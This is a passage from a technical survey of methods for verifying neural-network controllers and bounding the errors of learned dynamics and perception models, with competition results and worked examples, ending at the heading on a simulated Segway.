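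The lower line involves a choice. When a neuron's input can be positive or negative, ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for any α between 0 and 1, and the best α depends on the rest of the network. Take a network that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, as a speed command with a maximum might:

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1

The true maximum is 1. With α = 0 or α = 1 for the second neuron, the linear upper bound is 1.5. Setting α = 0.75 lowers it to 1.125, the lowest bound that a single pair of lines of this kind can give.

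To close the remaining gap, the tool splits the problem. For x in [0, 1] the first neuron is always active and equals x + 0.5 exactly, and α = 1 for the second gives an upper bound of 1. For x in [−1, 0] the second neuron is always off, and the bound is 0.5. The larger of the two is the true maximum. (Splitting also rescues interval arithmetic in the absolute-value example, because one neuron is off on each side of 0.)

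Repeated splitting of this kind is called branch-and-bound. The tool bounds the output over the whole region, stops if the bound proves the property, and otherwise divides the region and repeats the process on each part. It can divide the range of an input, which suits controllers with a handful of inputs, or split on whether a neuron is active or inactive, which suits image networks with thousands of inputs. If k neurons could be either active or inactive, there can be 2^k cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network, and speed depends largely on having bounds tight enough to settle most cases after a few splits.

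### What the tools can prove about networks on their own

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests what these methods can verify. Each test instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must either prove the property or produce an input that violates it. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

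α,β-CROWN won in 2026. It combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch-and-bound. The α refers to the adjustable slopes, and the β to how it builds the splits into the bounds. On the regular track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 and had no incorrect results. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

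The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some of them allow only a single pixel to change. The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN failed on 77 of 200 instances involving two small vision transformers, which have about 70,000 parameters each, even though no pixel could change by more than 1/255 of its range. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so the benchmark would rarely reveal a false claim of proof, and ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

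Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One image classifier in the competition was trained this way and classified 83.5% of test images correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of the images were classified correctly and would remain so under pixel changes of up to 2/255. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

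The benchmark closest to language is safeNLP. Its networks take 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from a sentence, and sort the sentence into one of two classes, such as whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier has to show that every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right class. The two best tools settled all 1,080 instances, but 662 of the answers were counterexamples. The verified networks have about 4,000 parameters, and the proofs do not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers.

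#### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers have bugs, so their proofs can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN had one. Even without bugs, a proof may not hold for the deployed network, because many verification algorithms assume exact real-number arithmetic, while the network runs in floating point and rounds at every operation. Two implementations of the same network can round differently, so an input very close to the boundary of a property may violate it on one machine and satisfy it on another. The organisers dealt with this by evaluating every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the implementation. Their long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can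 check.

### Keeping the set small over many steps

Verifying a controller in its loop is harder than verifying the network alone, because each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation. In the vehicle example without disturbances, the width of the true range of distances halves at every step, but the width of the computed interval grows by half in each of the first three steps. After ten steps, the computed interval is nearly 12 times its original width.

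The cure is again to remember which quantities depend on each other. A zonotope does this by writing each state variable as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. The vehicle's starting distance becomes 2.1 + 0.1a, where a is a symbol. As long as the neuron stays active, the speed is 5.5 + 0.5a, with the same a. The next distance is then

(2.1 + 0.1a) − 0.1(5.5 + 0.5a) + 0.02b = 1.55 + 0.05a + 0.02b

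where the new symbol b stands for the combined effect of c and w. This gives the range [1.48, 1.62], which is exact, and after three steps the method gives the true range of 1.09 to 1.185. The false alarm is gone.

Zonotopes are exact for linear operations. When a neuron could be either active or off, the tool has to enclose its output between two parallel lines and add a new symbol for the gap. Symbols accumulate with every such neuron and every step, and merging them to save memory loses some of the dependence between variables.

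Nonlinear dynamics bend a set into shapes that no zonotope can match. A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval that contains everything the polynomial leaves out. The polynomial preserves the curvature, and only the small interval is subject to the kind of growth that made the interval calculation useless. Polynomial zonotopes also capture curvature, by allowing products of symbols.

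The OVERT algorithm replaces the nonlinear dynamics with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. Air drag on a car, for example, depends on the square of its speed v. For v between 30 and 32, v² lies between the parallel lines 62v − 961 and 62v − 960, a gap of 1. With two pieces, each covering half the range, the gap falls to 1/4. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, so the tool can give a solver several steps of the whole loop as one problem instead of enclosing the set of reachable states after each step. Every extra piece, neuron and step adds cases for the solver to consider.

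If the computed set is still too large, the tool can divide the starting set and verify each part separately. This nearly always helps, but each additional variable it divides multiplies the number of parts.

### Results for complete control loops

The ARCH workshop runs a friendly competition for neural network controllers in closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, which makes them far smaller than the networks in VNN-COMP.

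| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | Four tools proved it |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | Three tools proved it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | Two tools proved it |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | Two tools proved it |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | Four tools proved it |
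| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | No tool settled it |

The choice of method made a large difference for the quadrotor. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, took 33 seconds to prove that the aircraft reaches the required altitude. CROWN-Reach, which combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the dynamics, divided the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach, also based on Taylor models, succeeded only when starting positions and speeds were limited to a hundredth of the required range.

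The training method made an equally large difference in the navigation task, where a robot has to avoid an obstacle on its way to a goal. CORA needed 412 seconds for a controller trained in the usual way, on single points, and 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states.

No tool has solved the docking problem, in which a spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that shrinks as it nears its target. Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit, but the starting set may matter as much. At the worst corner of that set, the spacecraft begins at a speed of 0.396 against a limit of 0.403, so overestimating its speed by 2% is enough to cause a false alarm. JuliaReach did prove safety when the range of starting velocities was half as wide, which leaves a much larger margin below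 the limit.

Long runs of short steps are also difficult to verify. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in its ten-second test. CORA verified it only after the starting set was shrunk to 40% of its width in each direction, and CROWN-Reach's result was inconclusive.

The tools found counterexamples in several benchmarks. All three tools that tried a 12-variable aircraft model found runs that violate its specification within two seconds. Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, models a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It uses nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The pilot may respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations, but the analyses used a fixed rule for choosing one. For an initial vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety over ten one-second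 steps when the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation when the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together. The safety proof is valid but not enough to rely on in flight, because the pilot's response is a disturbance and the proof covers only one rule for choosing it.

The result also depends on how a tool models the controller's timing. Three tools proved that a controller moves a pendulum into its target range on time, but a fourth, immrax, found that it fails. The first three modelled the controller as holding each action for 0.05 seconds, while immrax modelled it as reacting continuously.

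The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the list of solved and unsolved cases hardly changed. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach cut its time on one pendulum problem from 40 minutes to 14.

### ACAS Xu with the aircraft in the loop

An early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has become the field's standard test case. Its designers computed the best advice for every situation in advance and stored it in a large table. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and chooses among five advisories: a strong or weak turn to either side, or no action.

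Researchers have mostly verified properties of a single decision, for example that the network will command a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the first checks took days, and some never finished. In VNN-COMP 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes per instance, proving 139 and refuting 47. But a network can satisfy all of these properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision through a sequence of individually reasonable turns.

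*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) checks the whole control loop. It works backwards from the unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. For each set of unsafe states, the method computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keeps only the states from which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads there. It repeats this until no earlier states remain, in which case the set is unreachable, or until it finds a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. Encounters begin there because that distance is outside the system's operating range.

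Bak and Tran avoided bounding the networks' outputs by rounding the state to a grid before passing it to the networks. They then only had to run the networks on finitely many input values, which works for any architecture but only when the networks have few inputs. A proof obtained this way applies to the system with rounding. When the method failed to prove safety, they refined the grid and eventually found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, let the aircraft collide.

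Bak and Tran assumed that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each advisory exactly and at once. The collision they found is stronger evidence against the networks because it happens even under these favourable conditions. With tighter limits on the drone's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe, but this proof has limited value in real airspace because it relies on the same assumptions, and they checked for collisions only once per second.

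### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The methods so far analyse a given controller. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability asks from which states any controller could keep the system safe, and treats the problem as a game. The controller chooses actions u to keep the safety function h as high as possible, and an opponent chooses disturbances d to push it as low as possible. The value V(x, t) is the lowest level that h reaches between time t and a final time T when both sides play optimally from state x. If the system moves according to dx/dt = F(x, u, d), the value satisfies

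min{ h(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · F(x, u, d) } = 0

with V(x, T) = h(x). Here ∇V is the gradient of V with respect to the state. The first term inside the braces is zero when h is already at its lowest point. Otherwise the second term is zero, which means that V stays constant along the path of optimal play. The states with V ≥ 0 are exactly those from which the controller can avoid harm until T, whatever the disturbance does within its limits.

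For a vehicle with limited brakes, the solution is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the vehicle can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, and a disturbance such as a slope can take away up to 1 of this. With distance x and forward speed v, and enough time for the vehicle to stop, the value is

V = x − v²/8 − 1

Its derivative along the path is −v + (v/4)(u − d), which is zero when u = 5 and d = 1, as the equation requires. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle must be at least 13.5 metres from the wall. The backup-controller formula in the previous section, which did not account for disturbances, gave 11 metres.

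V avoids the problem with hand-made barriers because it accounts for actuator limits from the start and gives the largest possible safe set. A filter can use V by letting the learned controller act until V is close to zero, then applying the optimal action. However, V ≥ 0 establishes only controlled invariance, so verifying a particular network requires replacing the maximum over u with the network's own action.

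The equation usually can't be solved by hand, so a computer solves it on a grid. With 100 points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points and one with three needs a million. Six variables would need a trillion points, which would take eight terabytes to store for a single copy of V, and the 12-variable quadrotor would need 10^24 points. The grid solution is approximate, so a strict proof also needs a bound on the numerical error.

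One way to avoid the grid is to train a neural network to approximate V and then verify the result. VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of this kind, cersyve, with systems of two to six state variables. The dynamics and the controller are built into the network, so a standard verifier can check over a whole bounded region whether the certificate excludes all harmful states and whether its safe set is forward invariant. Three tools settled all 12 cases, showing that six certificates were valid and six were not.

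## Bounding the error of a learned dynamics model

The interval calculation for the vehicle assumed that the model error w never exceeds 0.01 metres. An engineer who has measured the tyres and the floor may be able to justify such a limit. If the model is a neural network trained on recorded data, the engineer can check its error only at the recorded points and has to prove that the limit holds at all the points in between.

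### From training points to the space between them

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, derive a limit from how quickly the error can change. Let f be the true rule for the next state and m the learned model, so that the model error at state x and action u is f(x, u) − m(x, u). At a recorded pair (x̄, ū) the engineer can compute this error, because the recording includes the true next state. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the error, moving from the recorded pair to a new one changes the error by at most L times the distance between them. The triangle inequality then gives

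‖f(x, u) − m(x, u)‖ ≤ L‖(x, u) − (x̄, ū)‖ + ‖f(x̄, ū) − m(x̄, ū)‖

To cover a whole region with one figure, take the worst case of each term:

E = Lb + t

Here b is the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest training point, and t is the largest error at a training point. The true next state is then within E of the predicted one everywhere in the region.

In the one-dimensional example, a straight line approximates a curve between −1 and 2, with L = 0.1919, b = 0.3633 and t = 0.1161. The product Lb is 0.0697, so E = Lb + t is about 0.186. The training error t makes up nearly two thirds of E. More data would shrink b, but bringing E below 0.1161 would require a model that fits the training data better.

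The constant L bounds the slope of the error, which can be much smaller than the slope of f. Suppose f and m both have a slope of about 5, but their difference has a slope of at most 0.1. At a distance of 0.3 from the nearest training point, the bound has grown by only 0.03. If we knew only that neither slope exceeds 5, we would have to allow for one function rising while the other falls, and the bound would grow by 3.

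L may be much larger outside the region that the data cover, so the bound is unreliable there. Knuth and colleagues therefore define a trusted domain of all state-action pairs within a radius r of a training point, after discarding training points where the model fits unusually badly. A larger r gives the agent more states and actions to use, but it can also increase b and therefore E.

The planner must stay at least E inside the edge of this domain, so r must be larger than E. Since b is at most r, E is at most Lr + t. This bound is less than r whenever L < 1 and r > t/(1 − L). In the one-dimensional example, the threshold for r is 0.144. If L is 1 or more, the error bound may grow as fast as the domain, and the method fails.

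### Estimating the constant from sampled slopes

The smallest valid L depends on f, which is unknown. We can estimate it by sampling pairs of points, dividing the change in error by the distance for each pair, and taking the largest ratio. This estimate is never too high, but it can be too low because the error may change faster between the samples.

Knuth and colleagues correct for this with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They draw many batches of pairs and record the largest slope in each batch. As the batches grow, the distribution of these maxima can settle into only three families of shapes, and only one, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper limit:

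Prob(largest slope ≤ s) = exp(−((c − s)/a)^k) for s < c

Fitting this curve to the recorded maxima gives an estimate of its upper limit c, which is the L they want. They then add a margin of 1.96 standard errors, so that the result should be at least the true L with probability ρ = 0.975. For the quadrotor described below, the fit gave 0.205 and the margin was 0.011, so they used 0.216. Before accepting a fit, they apply a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the observed maxima.

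### Planning with a correction at every step

A model whose error is at most E at each step could still be off by 100E or more after 100 steps. Knuth and colleagues prevent this by correcting the action at every step. They require a model of the form m(x, u) = m₀(x) + m₁(x)u, in which the action u enters linearly. If the system ends up at x̃ instead of a nearby planned state, the controller solves a linear equation for the action that, according to the model, leads from x̃ to the next planned state. The real system then arrives within E of that state, so the earlier error does not carry over.

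The planner must know in advance that such an action will exist wherever the system ends up within E of the plan. The corrected action differs from the planned action u by at most

‖m₁⁺‖(L₁E‖u‖ + L₀E) / (1 − ‖m₁⁺‖L₁E)

where L₀ and L₁ are Lipschitz constants of m₀ and m₁, and ‖m₁⁺‖ is the amount of action needed per unit of change in the state. The planner rejects a step if the denominator is zero or negative, or if the correction could exceed the actuator limits. For the vehicle, m₀ is x and m₁ is −0.1, so L₀ = 1, L₁ = 0 and ‖m₁⁺‖ = 10. With E = 0.01, the correction is at most 0.1 metres per second. The plan must keep that much speed in reserve in both directions, so a vehicle with no reverse gear could not plan to stand still.

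The planner grows a tree of possible paths from the start. It adds a step only if the planned state-action pair is within r − E of a training point, a correcting action exists, and no obstacle is within E of the new state. At the goal, it also checks that the system can keep returning to the same state indefinitely by applying corrections.

The equation has a solution for every possible error only if the system has at least as many controls as state variables. This excludes most vehicles. A car has two main controls, steering and acceleration, but at least four state variables (two for position, one for heading and one for speed). An ordinary quadrotor has four controls, one per rotor, and 12 state variables, so the experiments used a simplified quadrotor with six controls and six state variables.

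### Simulated quadrotors and robot arms

Knuth and colleagues compared their planner with a baseline planner that used a learned model without these checks. For the two-variable system and the quadrotor without obstacles, they ran the baseline both with the same model and with one trained on slightly more data, and reported the smaller error. For the arm without obstacles, they ran the baseline only with a model trained on the larger data set.

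| System | Training points | Estimate of L | Bound E | Worst deviation from plan | Same, ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test system | 9,000 | 0.118 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.21 |
| Quadrotor | 9,000,000 | 0.216 | 0.134 | 0.011 | 153.26 |
| Robot arm, seven joints | 2,475 | 0.088 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.265 |
| Robot arm with obstacles | 15,266 | 0.166 | 0.111 | 0.107 | Hit the table |

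The deviation stayed below E in every case. (The paper gives the quadrotor's worst deviation as 0.011 in one place and 0.008 in another.) The quadrotor flew 500 different plans past obstacles and the arm carried out 20 plans, all without a collision. The arm result is weaker because it covers fewer plans and because the software checked for collisions only at randomly chosen joint positions near the plan, so it could have missed a collision.

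Corrections helped most in the two-variable system, where they reduced the average worst deviation from 12.84 to 0.099 on the same plans. But their effectiveness depends on the model's accuracy. When the ordinary planner took the quadrotor outside the training data, correcting its course raised the average worst deviation from 4.3 to 10.6.

The quadrotor also shows how much data the method needs. Its states and actions together have 12 dimensions, so nine million points are equivalent to a grid with fewer than four values along each axis. All the points came from near-hovering flight, with tilt angles of at most 9 degrees.

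### Weak points of the guarantee

The theorem requires valid values for L, L₀ and L₁. If each estimate is high enough with probability ρ and the samples for each are independent, all three are valid with probability ρ³, or 92.7% for ρ = 0.975. Without independence, the probability is still at least 92.5%, since the three chances of failure add up to 7.5%. These probabilities are over the sampled data, not over runs. If the estimates are valid, the guarantee holds for any length of time.

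Even the 0.975 is only approximate, because the theory holds in the limit as the number of pairs in each batch goes to infinity. In their first arm experiment, Knuth and colleagues had 275 samples for estimating L, which make at most 137 separate pairs to divide into batches. Reusing samples would give more pairs, but the pairs would no longer be independent.

The goodness-of-fit test can't make up for this. Its p-values were between 0.37 and 0.58, far above the rejection threshold of 0.05, but failing to reject a curve doesn't show that the curve is right. The usual version of the test is also too lenient when the curve's parameters are estimated from the same data, as they were here. Suppose the error varies gently for inputs between 0 and 1, except in a strip one thousandth wide, where it rises by 0.01. The true constant is about 10, but only about one random pair in 10,000 has a slope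 above 1. A few thousand pairs would probably miss the strip, and the fit could still look excellent.

The search for r adds a further bias. The algorithm enlarges the domain and re-estimates L until r exceeds E, and underestimating L makes this condition easier to meet. The final estimate of L is therefore more likely to be too low than a single estimate would be.

The printed proof also has a gap. The bound E applies to the state and action that the system actually executes, which can both differ from the plan, but the planner keeps only the planned pair at a distance of E from the domain's edge. In the quadrotor model, an action of size 1 moves the state by about 0.1 per step, so undoing an error of 0.134 could take a change of 1.34 in the action, ten times the margin. A complete proof would also have to shrink the domain by the size of the correction. The gap probably did no harm in these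 runs, because the observed deviations of at most 0.011 need corrections of only about 0.11.

The method fails when the dynamics are random, because the same state and action can then lead to two different outcomes, making the slope between those samples infinite. Noise of a tenth of a millimetre is enough to produce a slope of 1 between two points that far apart. All the experiments used deterministic simulations, whereas every physical robot has some sensor noise and slippage. Knuth and colleagues suggest estimating the constant for the average outcome and modelling the noise separately, but they leave this to future work.

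### Certified constants for networks

L₀ and L₁ depend only on the learned model, whose weights are available, so software can prove upper bounds on both instead of estimating them. This would raise the confidence from ρ³ to ρ. Analyzing the network cannot prove a bound on L, because L also depends on the unknown f.

The simplest certificate is the product of the largest singular values of the layers' weight matrices. Each value is the most that its layer can stretch a vector. ReLU neurons never increase the distance between two inputs, so they contribute a factor of 1. For the two-neuron network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each layer has a largest singular value of √2, so the product is 2. The network computes the absolute value of x, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

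*LipSDP*, the method introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), uses more information about the neurons. Suppose the input changes by Δ and the two neurons' outputs change by a and b. The output of a ReLU moves in the same direction as its input and never further, so a(Δ − a) ≥ 0 and b(−Δ − b) ≥ 0. The network's output changes by a + b, and

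Δ² − (a + b)² = (Δ − a + b)² + 2a(Δ − a) + 2b(−Δ − b)

No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than the input does, which proves that the constant is 1. LipSDP finds such proofs automatically by searching for the weights on the neuron inequalities (here 2 and 2) that give the smallest provable constant. This search is a semidefinite program, like the search for sum-of-squares barriers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the general form for any activation function whose slope stays between two known limits.

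LipSDP's program grows quickly with the size of the network. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* that computing the exact constant is NP-hard. Even LipSDP's relaxation involves one very large matrix constraint, which they split into an equivalent set of smaller ones. The split loses no accuracy and helps most with deep networks. However, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than multiplying the layers' norms. Knuth and colleagues could not use LipSDP on their networks, the largest of which had a single hidden layer of 4,000 neurons.

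Developers can also impose a Lipschitz constant during training. Spectral normalisation rescales a layer's weight matrix after each training step if its largest singular value exceeds a chosen limit. The product of the layers' limits is then a valid Lipschitz constant for the finished network, but the network cannot represent any steeper function.

### Gaussian processes

The main statistical alternative treats the unknown function as a random draw from a Gaussian process. A kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated. A common choice is exp(−distance²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ determines how fast the correlation fades. Given data, the method produces a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the data and larger elsewhere. The usual guarantee has the form

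|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for every x, with probability at least 1 − δ

In one version of the theory, this holds because f is a random draw from the assumed process. In another, f can be any fixed function whose norm, a measure of roughness that depends on the kernel, is at most B, and the factor β depends on B, the noise and the amount of data.

With the kernel above and one noise-free observation, β equals B, and near the observation σ(x) is about the distance from x to the observation, divided by ℓ. The bound therefore grows there at a rate of about B/ℓ, just as a Lipschitz bound grows at a rate of L. Someone still has to supply B and ℓ, because data alone can't establish them, and the same is true of L. This kernel also assumes that f is extremely smooth, which excludes any function with a kink, such as one describing the motion of a robot's foot as it meets the floor.

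Gaussian processes can handle random noise, which the trusted-domain method can't. But according to Knuth and colleagues, their predicted uncertainty grows without limit over a long plan unless a feedback controller is already available. Their training time also grows with the cube of the number of data points. For the nine million points in the quadrotor experiment, the correlation matrix alone would take up about 650 terabytes.

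In practice, engineers often fit the kernel to the data and use three standard deviations as the bound, without establishing B. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, tested this on 1,000 samples of a cosine. The predictions were very accurate, but the true value was outside the interval at 36% of test points, because the intervals had shrunk faster than the errors. On six real data sets with two input variables, the same method's intervals missed fewer than 1% of points, while those of two faster neural approximations missed 16–37% and 63–95%.

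### Worst-case bounds that grow with distance

Ataei and colleagues want a non-probabilistic error bound that grows with distance from the training data. If f and the network share a known Lipschitz constant L_f, one such bound is 2L_f times the distance to the nearest training point, plus the largest possible noise. The factor is 2 because the two functions could change in opposite directions.

They tighten this bound with splines, which are chains of polynomials joined at points called knots. Suppose straight lines join points on a cosine at knots 0.1 apart. Midway between two knots, the simple bound is 2 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.1. But the second derivative of a cosine never exceeds 1 in size, which limits the error to ½ × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00125. The stronger smoothness assumption makes the bound 80 times smaller. Their network, K-DAREK, passes its inputs through a spectrally normalised block and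 then through splines. Its total error bound is the spline error plus the product of the first block's error and the splines' Lipschitz constant.

The guarantee is conditional on L_f, which Ataei and colleagues estimate from the training data. They tested what happens when this estimate is too low, using a noisy cosine with a true constant of 10:

| Share of the estimated constant used | Average bound | Points outside the bound |
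|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.98 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.32 | 6.6% |
| 10% | 0.52 | 44.5% |

The network's prediction error was nearly the same in all three cases, so the constant can be wrong even when the network predicts accurately. The paper attributes the 1.5% to the added noise.

However, in another experiment with no added noise, 0.27% of points fell outside K-DAREK's bound, and 8.48% fell outside that of its predecessor, DAREK. A valid worst-case bound would have had no violations, so some assumption must have failed. It may be the assumption that all the error at the knots comes from the splines. The problem may also lie in the first block's error bound, which multiplies the distance by the Lipschitz constant only once, although the learned and ideal blocks could move in opposite directions.

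A valid bound can also be too loose to be useful. In the test where the Gaussian process missed 36% of points, K-DAREK missed none, but its average bound was 2.07. A cosine stays between −1 and 1, so always predicting zero would give an error of at most 1. In a separate test, removing spectral normalisation raised the average bound from 10 to 2,379 but left the accuracy almost unchanged.

Ataei and colleagues also used K-DAREK's bounds in a barrier-function filter for a vehicle moving among other agents, and reported that the average collision rate fell from 1.8% to 1.1%. If the bounds had been valid and the filter had always had a safe action available, there would have been no collisions.

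### Why an average error cannot replace a pointwise bound

All these methods bound the error at each point, which takes far more work than averaging it over a test set. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Chandra, Navneet and colleagues, 2026) offers a safety theorem that appears to need only the average error. The paper's agent controls traffic signals at 16 simulated intersections using a learned model. It also has a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far traffic is from an uncongested state and should decrease whenever queues or waiting times exceed their limits.

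Their Theorem 4.14 claims that the expected long-run violation is at most δ/κ if the model error is below

(δ + κD) / (K(1 + J))

Here κ is the required rate of decrease, δ is a small allowance, D is the average violation, K is a Lipschitz constant of V, and J limits how strongly the model responds to changes in the state. The measured error of 0.074 was below the threshold of 0.089, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the theorem's conditions hold.

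The measured error is the mean, over all recorded transitions, of the prediction error divided by the size of the true next state (plus a small constant). The proof also defines the error as an average, but its next step uses that average as a limit on the error of each individual prediction. This is invalid because an average of 0.074 allows up to 83% of transitions to have errors above 0.089, as long as the rest are predicted almost perfectly.

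An average error is not enough for this proof, even though the theorem's conclusion is about an expected value. A different proof might be able to use an average, but it would need the average absolute error, which can't be found by multiplying the average relative error by the average size of the state. Suppose nine states have size 1 and no error, and a tenth has size 100 and a relative error of 0.74. The average relative error is 0.074 and the average size is 10.9. Their product is about 0.8, but the average absolute error is 7.4. In traffic, the large states are the congested ones, where the guarantee matters most. The average would also have to cover the states that the trained controller visits, particularly those where a limit is already exceeded, which may be rare in the recorded data.

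Chandra and colleagues also use the learned model's sensitivity J in place of the real system's, which they acknowledge is only a proxy. In their proof, the threshold's denominator includes the average size of the state, but the theorem omits this factor. With the factor included, an error of 0.074 passes only if the average size is below about 1.2, and that size depends on the units used for queues and waiting times. Oddly, the threshold also rises with D, so a controller that violates the limits more often can pass with a worse model.

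The method seems to help in simulation, where 95.2% of episodes had no violations, compared with 71.4% when the agent trained without the Lyapunov constraint. But V decreased as required only 92.3% of the time, and the evidence for safety comes from the simulated episodes rather than the theorem.

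## Bounding the error of learned perception

A safety filter checks its condition at the estimated state, so if the estimate is wrong, the filter can allow an unsafe action even when its calculations are correct. Suppose the vehicle is 1.2 metres from the wall, but its sensor reads 1.5 metres. With g = 0.5, the discrete-time filter allows speeds up to 5 × (1.5 − 1) = 2.5 metres per second, and one step at that speed takes the vehicle to 0.95 metres from the wall, past its limit of 1 metre. The sensor now reads 1.25 metres, so the filter still allows forward motion. If the error stays at 0.3 metres, the vehicle can keep moving forward until the sensor reads 1 metre and the wall is only 0.7 metres away.

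### A barrier condition that allows for perception error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, make the filter's condition strict enough to hold at every state the sensor reading could have come from. In the notation used earlier, dh/dt = q + p·u, where q is the rate at which h changes with no action and p is the effect of the action. The ordinary barrier condition requires

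c(x, u) = q(x) + p(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

at the true state x. The filter has only an estimate x̂, so it can compute c(x̂, u) but not c(x, u). Suppose the estimate is never more than e_max away from the true state, and let L_q, L_p and L_α be Lipschitz constants of q(x), p(x) and α(h(x)). Moving from x̂ to x then changes the first term of c by at most L_q e_max and the last by at most L_α e_max. The middle term can change by up to L_p e_max‖u‖, because the action multiplies any error in p. Therefore

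c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − e_max(L_q + L_α + L_p‖u‖)

The filter requires the right-hand side to be non-negative, which guarantees that the left-hand side is too.

For the vehicle in continuous time, q = 0, p = −1 and α(h) = γ(x − 1), so L_q and L_p are zero and L_α is γ. The condition becomes u ≤ γ(x̂ − 1 − e_max), which subtracts the largest possible error from every reading. With γ = 5 and e_max = 0.3, a reading of 1.5 metres limits the speed to 1 metre per second instead of 2.5. The vehicle now stops when the sensor reads 1.3 metres. If the error is −0.3, it stops 1.6 metres from the wall, which is 0.6 metres too early.

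The term with ‖u‖ matters when the effect of an action depends on the state. If the vehicle approaches the wall at an angle θ, its distance to the wall shrinks at the rate u cos θ. The slope of cos θ is at most 1 in magnitude, so an error of 0.1 radians in θ can change the approach speed by up to 1 metre per second when u is 10, but only by up to 0.1 when u is 1. When the vehicle's heading is uncertain, a filter can therefore limit the effect of the error by choosing gentler actions.

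The theorem requires three Lipschitz constants and a valid error bound for every measurement. For every measurement and estimate that can arise in the safe set, at least one action must also satisfy the stricter condition with some margin. Under the usual smoothness conditions on h, any locally Lipschitz controller that always satisfies the stricter condition then keeps the system in the safe set. The constants must also hold slightly beyond the safe set, since an estimate can fall outside it while the true state is inside.

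A suitable action exists if p is larger than its possible error L_p e_max, because a strong enough action then outweighs the uncertainty. One also exists if doing nothing is safe enough, meaning that q + α(h) exceeds (L_q + L_α)e_max. Dean and colleagues turn these two cases into a limit on the perception system's error in each state. However, the theorem puts no limit on u, so the required action may be stronger than the motors can deliver.

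The theorem also assumes that a single measurement determines the whole state. This fails if two corridors look alike, or if the state includes speed, which a still image doesn't show. Estimators that combine measurements over time can recover speed, but Dean and colleagues leave them to future work.

### The simulated Segway

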